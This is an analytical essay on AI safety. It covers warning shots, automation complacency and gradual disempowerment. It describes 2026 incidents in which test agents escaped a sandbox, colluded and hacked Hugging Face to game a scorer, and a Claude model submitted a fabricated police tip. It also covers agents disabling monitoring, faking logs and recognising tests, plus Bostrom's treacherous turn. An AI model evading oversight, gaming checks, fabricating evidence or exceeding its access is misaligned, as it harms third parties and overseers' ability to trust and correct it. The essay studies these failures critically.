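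Suppose AI can instantly do 80% of capability research but only 50% of alignment research, and people do the rest at their old pace. Capabilities then advance five times as fast, and alignment twice as fast. If superintelligence was ten years away, it is now two years away, and alignment researchers will be worse prepared for it because they will get four years' worth of work done instead of ten.

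For safety to gain more, something would have to change. Companies could give safety research a much larger share of their AI researchers and chips, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note reports that OpenAI broke its promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured. A shortage of chips could also slow capability research more than alignment research, because capability research needs huge training runs, while some alignment experiments take half an hour on one chip.

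Researchers could also make more of alignment measurable. Wen and colleagues think that designing good tests is becoming the main bottleneck, and that handing well-defined problems to AI would free people to work on vaguer ones.

Finally, governments or companies could hold capabilities back once AI can help with alignment research. In the example above, if superintelligence stayed ten years away while alignment research went twice as fast, researchers would do twenty years' worth of work. Some proposals for a deliberate slowdown rely on automated research for this reason. The most important period is between the first AI that can do good alignment research and the first that could take over. Extra years before that period give alignment researchers little automated help, even if AI is very useful for other work.

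### Tools for forecasting, coordination and defence

AI can also reduce the danger without solving alignment. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought propose speeding up the applications that would most help people get through the arrival of advanced AI. Some would help people see what is coming, such as tools that make forecasts or check claims. Others would help rivals cooperate, such as tools that find terms two governments could both accept, or that check whether each is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets to the other. A third group would defend against particular threats, such as engineered diseases.

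Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that companies would build many of these tools eventually. But when AI is advancing quickly, having a tool a few months earlier could make a large difference. People can speed up its development by collecting the data it needs, building the software around it and paying for the computing power, even if they have no influence over the underlying models.

Building tools such as forecasting systems is a better use of narrow AI than asking it to solve alignment, because many of these tools can be useful long before AI has good research judgement. Some are also easier to check. If a forecasting system makes a thousand predictions about the next six months, anyone can score them when the six months are over. But a good record on elections and oil prices would be weaker evidence that its forecasts about superintelligence are reliable, and governments might ignore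 those forecasts anyway.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the advantage at first. For example, AI may be able to attack hospitals and power grids before anyone has used it to secure them all. Better defences would still make a longer period before superintelligence safer, but they wouldn't protect people from a misaligned superintelligence that invented new kinds of attack.

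### An AI that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to avoid the dilemma about safe and capable systems by building an AI that has no goals of its own. He and his colleagues set out the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he founded a nonprofit called LawZero that year to pursue it. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would produce theories that might explain its observations and assign each theory a probability. The other would use those theories to answer questions, also giving its answers as probabilities.

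A Scientist AI would try to explain human writing rather than imitate it. Suppose a company announces that its new model is safe. A language model learns to write similar announcements, while a Scientist AI would consider why the company wrote this one, including that the claim might be true and that the company might want to sell the model. Its answers wouldn't depend on what pleased its users, which should remove one cause of the misleading write-ups that Epoch found.

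Bengio and his colleagues want to use such a system for research, including research on how to build superintelligence safely. It could also estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

Branwen's argument about tools and agents applies here. The Claude agents did well on alignment problems largely because they could run one experiment after another and learn from each result. A Scientist AI could suggest the next experiment, but the research would go more slowly if a person had to approve and run each one. People could automate that step. They could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. A cautious laboratory could refuse to do this, but a Scientist AI would be safe only as long as everyone with access to it also refused.

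## Do incidents and warning signs lead to action?

Safety methods protect people only if companies and governments use them, and many researchers expect that it will take an accident to make them do so. They call a harmful or alarming AI incident that stops short of catastrophe a warning shot. A longer period before superintelligence leaves room for more of these. But an incident makes later systems safer only if several things happen in turn:

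- *A failure happens on a survivable scale.* It may not, if an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed.
- *Somebody notices.* Companies run more AI agents than people can watch, and outsiders may not know that an AI caused their problem.
- *People read it correctly.* They may mistake a dangerous tendency for a software bug, or the other way round.
- *Somebody with power acts.* A company may fear losing customers to a rival, and a government may lack the expertise or the legal authority.
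- *The action addresses the cause.* A company can block one kind of bad behaviour and leave in place whatever produced it.

If each of these happens 80% of the time, only about a third of failures would lead to a real remedy, but five separate failures would give an 86% chance of at least one remedy. This is a reason to want a long period with many small incidents. But the calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and they probably aren't, because researchers who misunderstand the cause of one failure are likely to misunderstand later ones.

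### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it. When students sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% did. A fire alarm gets people out partly because everyone who hears it knows that leaving won't look foolish.

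Yudkowsky argued that no event would do the same for AGI, because experts would keep disagreeing until very late about how close it was. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how soon it will arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

Others expected plenty of warning. If AI improves gradually, as Barak argues, its faults should appear first in systems too weak to do much damage. In 2021, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned the comparison with fire alarms, arguing that people often respond to danger without an alarm, as evidence builds up and they discuss it.

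The two sides are partly discussing different things. Yudkowsky's essay was about whether people would agree that AGI was near. A company can fix a dangerous product, and a state can sue the company, without taking a view on whether AGI is near.

### When disasters change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy changes when people see a problem, somebody has a solution ready and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. A disaster can create such an opportunity, but the opportunity soon passes. Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He found that whether a disaster leads to new laws depends a lot on whether organised groups are ready to use it.

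The US Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a law about liability for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

After a disaster, lawmakers reach for proposals they already have, which may not address what went wrong. In the early 1960s the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, where a government reviewer had kept it off the market. Congress responded by reviving a stalled bill that had begun as an effort to lower drug prices. The best-known part of the resulting law required companies to prove that their drugs work, but thalidomide was an effective sedative.

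A long period of useful AI could therefore help by giving people time to prepare good proposals before an accident gets them adopted. But Birkland studied sudden events that the public and politicians learn about at the same time. A company may discover an AI incident months later in its own logs, and it then decides how to describe the incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the AI agents in the test away from the internet and from each other, but they found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined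 the attack. They got into dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They later gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to make cheating appear legitimate to the automated scorer. They don't seem to have wanted power or money. The scorer didn't run the check they were trying to fool, so the attack didn't improve their results. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

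OpenAI missed several chances to catch its agents leaving each other unauthorised messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the messages began during training on 12 May. One team saw some of them in late May, along with forbidden internet access, but the people who led the later security response didn't know how important this was. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared software store. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the agents' messages. OpenAI then restarted its evaluations, and the agents had a new message board on the day the rebuild finished.

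Hugging Face was quicker, detecting the intrusion and shutting it down without OpenAI's help, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, and OpenAI made the connection the next day, about eight weeks after its own team had seen early signs.

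OpenAI's first account was too reassuring. On 28 July the company said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). A month later, OpenAI reported that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, had also taken part and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI was still investigating in July, so this may have been an honest mistake, but anyone who relied on the July statement would have thought the problem was confined to one experimental model.

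The outside investigators could answer only some of the important questions. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked and whether the planned fixes would help. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though Sol was one of the models involved. They caught it making errors but not lying, and weren't confident they would have noticed a lie. One commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as US transport-accident investigators, by law if necessary.

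OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its own work in response. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, moved staff to safety and security, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It also made it compulsory to monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

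Some of the changes address causes. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that one training run had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. It is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

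The new monitoring is mainly a way to catch bad behaviour early. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this test was easier than catching an unfamiliar failure would be.

### The response from governments

State governments responded with their existing powers. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states demanding answers from the company.

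California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal idea much older than AI. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

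If California wins, the court could order changes that OpenAI wouldn't have made voluntarily. But the state filed its lawsuit four months after the attack, and a ruling may take much longer. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, superhuman AI researchers could exist by then.

### The false police tip

Anthropic had also been searching its records, and on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The timing suggests that one company's accident can lead its rivals to check for similar incidents.

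Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In all four incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence of bad aims than a deliberate escape would be.

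Anthropic reported further cases on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal.

In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks and perform them on random web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

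Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports. The police hadn't known about the tip because their system had marked it as spam. They called the delay "unacceptable". The spam filter probably saved detectives from wasting time on a false lead, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that.

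The meaning of the incident is less obvious. Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip fits this description poorly because Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The people who wrote the instructions were partly at fault, and better ones might have prevented the tip, but the gap doesn't explain why the model was willing to invent evidence in a murder case.

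Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, which blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Cutting off internet access effectively protects outsiders from Anthropic's tests, but it doesn't protect people who encounter Claude while customers are using it online. They have to rely on the other changes.

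### A model that OpenAI held back

Companies can also act on a warning before anything happens outside the laboratory. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

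Every step in the chain except perhaps the last seems to have worked here. OpenAI found the problem in testing, took it seriously and gave up a release while its rivals were launching models every few weeks. It had tightened its alignment requirements after the Hugging Face attack, so that incident may have contributed to the decision.

But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as failing, so a company with weaker standards could have released the same model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The release alone doesn't show whether OpenAI corrected whatever made the earlier model deceptive or trained the new one mainly to do better on the tests.

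### Do warnings now change behaviour?

The optimistic reading is that AI companies now respond to warnings much as other industries do after accidents. Within about three months, OpenAI paused training and shelved a flagship model, and Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures that outsiders would probably never have found. The companies gave up money or reputation by doing so, which makes these decisions better evidence than promises. They also acted without any agreement about how close superintelligence is. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that nothing will create such an agreement, but too pessimistic about what people will do without one.

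On the pessimistic reading, the companies repaired the particular systems that had failed and then carried on. Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The report shows how much was still going wrong, though it doesn't prove that the August repairs failed, since the behaviour may have been older and better monitoring finds more problems. Some people drew a broader lesson and called for AI development to slow down, but by early December no US law required a slowdown.

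The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", and OpenAI published six reports of worrying model behaviour in September. A rising count could mean that models are behaving worse, that companies are using more of them or that companies are looking harder for problems. Anthropic's count of serious intrusions, for example, rose from three to four only because staff found transcripts that the first search had missed.

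The optimists have the better case on whether companies act. Both OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they work, sometimes giving up a lot to do so. There is much less evidence that they fixed the causes of the problems, and outsiders have had little chance to check. The companies acted when most of the harm was slight and they could bear the losses from stopping, so these cases are only weak evidence of what they would do if stopping meant losing the lead to a rival.

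### Removing the signs but not the cause

Fixing a failure can make the situation more dangerous. When a company trains a model not to repeat a failure, the training may remove the tendency that caused it, or it may only teach the model to behave well in similar situations. The model passes the company's test either way, so if the tendency remains, the company has lost its warning sign.

In one example from security, OpenAI staff rebuilt the company's software store in July, which repaired the damage and wiped the agents' message board. But the agents were still inclined to cheat and cooperate, so they built another board.

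Training can have a similar effect, as in the Anthropic experiment where it fixed a model's behaviour only in chats. Anthropic had earlier found that leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios, and it has since reported substantial progress on those tests. In follow-up research, Anthropic describes other failures, such as altering records, hiding a change to code and coaching a human go-between. These could be new forms of an old problem, or unrelated problems that researchers hadn't looked for before.

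Models can also recognise when people are testing them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip. In tests that gave the model a chance to attempt murder or frame someone for a crime, it very often said it was being tested. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation, and declined to publish them in full. If training stopped the model from saying so but not from noticing the test, its results would look more trustworthy without being so.

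The logs may become less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found entries faked by the agents in about 7% of the agent transcripts they examined. All of these entries were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. More skilful agents could use the same ability to hide an incident from investigators.

Developers can guard against superficial repairs by keeping some tests out of training and by checking whether a fix also improves behaviour in very different situations. They can also look for the part of training that caused the failure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders should investigate the cause of serious incidents and judge whether the company's planned changes would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks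 or months. At the pace of Google's releases this autumn, a company could release several successors before investigators knew why the original model had failed.

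## Does a long good record make people careless?

Years without a serious accident give people a reason to stop examining a technology closely. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a future in which AI gradually takes over driving, factory work and some fighting. Now and then a driverless truck crashes or a military drone fires on civilians, and investigators blame the AI's poor judgement. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. After years of such data, people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

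Bostrom imagines a research group that develops a general AI and tests it in a closed environment, where its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who objects to releasing it has to argue against a real trend, a large industry and a history of false alarms. The group releases the AI, and disaster follows. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. The AI cooperates while it is weak because cooperation serves its aims, and it stops once it is strong enough to get its way without cooperating.

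Some versions of the story would be even harder to guard against. An AI might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers shut it down, think they have learned something important and trust a successor with similar goals too much. The AI's good behaviour may also be genuine at first. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives good advice and earns money until it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

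### What ten million safe uses prove

Suppose customers use a model ten million times without a serious failure. If the uses are independent and each has the same small chance of failure, *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^10,000,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10 million. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10 million.

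A failure rate of 3 in 10 million may still be too high. At a billion uses a day, it would mean up to 300 failures a day. People might accept that many wrong tax forms, but not that many attacks on power grids. The calculation also counts only the failures that people notice. If they notice one in ten, the same record shows only that the rate is below 3 in a million.

A bigger problem is that the calculation applies to later uses only if they come from the same process as the earlier ones. A new, more capable model is a new process, and so is the old model if customers give it access to their bank accounts. The extreme case is the treacherous turn, in which an AI seizes power only when it could succeed. If it never could have succeeded during those ten million uses, the record contains no trials of what it would do when it could.

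Optimists can reply that AI companies have changed the process many times. Ten safe models in a row, each more capable than the last, would be some evidence that greater capability doesn't by itself make models dangerous. But for this purpose the sample size is ten, however many times people used each model. If we treat the models as independent trials, the same calculation shows only that the next model's chance of being dangerous is below 26%. Getting below 5% would take 59 safe models in a row.

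Companies now release models so often that it might not take long to release 59. But a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor hardly counts as a separate trial. A record across models is therefore better evidence about another small step than about a large one. It supports Barak's hope of a long series of small steps, as long as no step suddenly gives an AI the chance to act on aims it has been hiding.

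Events in 2026 also made it harder to draw the false lesson Bostrom described, that smarter AI is always safer. OpenAI's long-running model was more inclined than its predecessors to look for ways round restrictions, and the Hugging Face attack involved some of the company's most capable systems. A decade without such incidents might make the false lesson easier to believe.

### People stop checking

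People can also become less careful without drawing any conclusion from the record. Automation complacency is the drop in human monitoring when an automated system usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In the study, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions and sometimes missed one.

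For some participants the routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. But when monitoring was their only task, participants did it very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

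People can evidently monitor a machine when they have nothing else to do, but someone who supervises AI agents usually has other work. The experiment also suggests that planting occasional faults could keep people alert, much as airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. But the experiment's sessions totaled only two hours, and nobody's life was at stake.

A decade earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why human supervisors are a weak safeguard. In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, she pointed out that designers automate a job because they think machines do it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person also has to take over when something goes wrong, which is usually when the job is hardest. But automation takes away the daily practice that would have prepared them for this, and they get less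 practice the more reliable the machine is.

Studying doctors at work is a more realistic test than using a simulator. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, with almost 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The tool ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

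Before the doctors started using the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the tool, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The two groups of patients may still have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools increase detection. So either the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, even with the AI's help, or fewer of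 the later patients had them.

Three months is also a short time for such experienced people to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI wasn't there, which would be easier to reverse than a lost skill. They add that if doctors who are used to AI do worse without it, trials that compare their results with and without AI will exaggerate how much it helps. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal". Nobody has yet clearly shown that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy.

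### Approving what agents do

Programmers now face Bainbridge's problem many times a day. Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, and users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so this figure alone is little evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

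The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The fall from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate how quickly people tire, because people who click without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner. But even the early figure of 17% is very low.

Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The checker became the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026. This is a small real example of the reasoning in Bostrom's story, in which people respond to mistakes by relying more on AI because it makes fewer of them. Anthropic's figures support the change for everyday accidents. They are weaker evidence about an agent that deliberately disguises a harmful command, particularly if the checker has similar blind spots. Even after Anthropic strengthened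 the checker, it missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may therefore supervise agents better if agents ask them fewer and more meaningful questions. Many current questions are hard to answer even for someone who is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, which can contain any code. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval.

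Review of finished code may also become less strict over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on public software projects over seven months. They approved 30.1% of the code in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

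Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would have the same effect, because reviewers would have less to criticise. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many faults the reviewers missed, and the data don't include that.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with controlled faults. In it, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed a check, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks didn't catch. The participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some made only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread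 it.

In earlier interviews, one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Hidden bad aims would give users no such warning, because the model's work would look fine. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

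Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may have learned to watch for signs of trouble instead of reading every request. How closely the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) checked depended on the task's risk and importance, but also on how much time they had. Such habits make sense when faults are accidental, but an adversary could exploit them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

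These findings suggest that complacency can develop quickly. It appeared within 20 minutes in the flight simulator and perhaps within a single session in Anthropic's study, so a long useful period may not make monitoring much worse than a short one. Loss of skill is more likely to grow with time. Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise automated factories had once done the work by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed already felt "rusty" from having AI write all their code. After twenty more years, many of the people checking AI's code might never have written much of their own.

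### When warnings become normal

Complacent people miss warnings because they have stopped looking. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different problem, in which people can see a warning and come to accept it. She studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after take-off in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that should have sealed a joint in a booster rocket had let hot gas escape.

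Engineers had first found damage to one of these rings after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design didn't allow for any damage, but the shuttle had come home safely, so they studied the problem, judged the risk acceptable and carried on. More damage followed, and each safe return made it seem more ordinary. In 1985 NASA made the problem a formal reason not to launch, then waived it for one flight after another. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing, but they couldn't prove it and their managers overruled them.

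In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, but their idea of an acceptable risk had shifted a little at a time. This contradicted the popular view that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. The managers also made the mistake in the example of the ten million uses by treating earlier safe flights as evidence about the next one, although none of those flights had taken off in such cold.

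AI companies could do the same with models that sometimes lie or cheat. If a company releases a model that cheats in 1% of long tasks and nothing terrible happens, the company may be more willing to accept 2% next time. Something like this has already happened among users. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission requests, and by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in it. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

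OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against a drift toward carelessness, but the company had just been through the Hugging Face attack. It would be harder for a company to keep to a strict limit after several years in which ignoring it would have done no visible harm. Writing the limit down in advance would help, though NASA's experience suggests that someone other than the people who want to launch should decide whether to waive it.

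### Losing control without a takeover

Whole societies might also come to depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could permanently lose control of their future in this way, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. They called this gradual disempowerment.

The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, a government could live on taxes from a few AI companies, much as some governments live on oil, and would have less reason to care what its citizens want. People who lost influence in one area would then lose it in others. With less economic power, they would have less political influence, which would make it harder to pass laws protecting their incomes. AI could also produce most of what they read and watch, and so shape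 what they ask for.

Each decision to replace people with AI could look sensible to whoever makes it. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that refuses to automate its army may fear its neighbours. Making every AI do what its developer intends wouldn't solve the problem, because an obedient AI would still help the company or the army compete. Kulveit and colleagues think that this process could end in human extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

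Critics doubt that people would lose so much if their AIs remained obedient. People could live on shares in AI companies or on taxes those companies pay, and their AI advisers could warn them if they were losing influence. These critics think serious disempowerment would require either misaligned AI or a small group taking power from everyone else, and people already worry about both.

Defenders of the argument reply that owning assets protects people less than being needed. Someone who loses their savings can earn more if others want their labour, but someone who lives entirely on dividends depends on the state to enforce their right to that income. An institution can also act in someone's name without taking their orders. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has very little say in how much it collects or how the money is used.

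However, the history of the monarchy also supports the critics. British kings noticed they were losing power, and people who are about to lose power often fight to keep it. Charles I fought a civil war over his and was executed, and James II had to flee the country.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) turns this into a general objection. Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that reinforce the loss of control but leave out those that would oppose it, such as political conflict and organised resistance. People also act on what they expect to happen. Customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless may similarly cause an upheaval long before it could.

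This makes a smooth, unopposed slide less likely but doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička expects the upheaval itself could be among the most serious disruptions. Resistance also works best while institutions still need people, since a strike does little if the employer can replace the strikers with software. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that outperforms human experts in many fields. A long period with weaker systems would therefore give people time to organise while they still had bargaining power, but also time to get used to handing over decisions.

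*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that things could go wrong even after a gentle takeoff in which the first superintelligent systems are fairly kind. Some AIs would copy themselves and seize resources more aggressively than others, and would come to dominate over many generations. The essay gives a rough estimate, with a great deal of uncertainty, that most biological humans would die out within 10 to 80 years. The argument assumes that no group becomes strong enough to enforce limits on the rest. If the argument is right, the good behaviour of early systems would be a poor guide to what later competition would produce.

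Dependence could make alignment harder even if none of this happens. Suppose researchers discover a dangerous tendency in a model that runs a country's hospitals. If the staff can still work without it, the government can switch it off while researchers look for the cause. If they can't, the government may have to keep it running and accept a quick fix. Hospitals could maintain the staff's skills by regularly practising without AI, but the better the AI's record, the more that practice would look like a waste of money.

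## Do safety institutions grow faster than the interests that resist them?

A government whose hospitals depend on an AI model will find it harder to regulate the model's supplier. In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) called this kind of problem the "dilemma of control". Early on, people can easily change a technology but can't foresee its social effects. By the time they see the effects, they often depend on the technology too heavily to change it easily.

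City governments could easily have restricted cars in 1900, for example, but nobody knew they would cause smog. By the early 1950s, when a chemist traced much of Los Angeles's smog to exhaust fumes, millions of people lived in places they could reach only by car.

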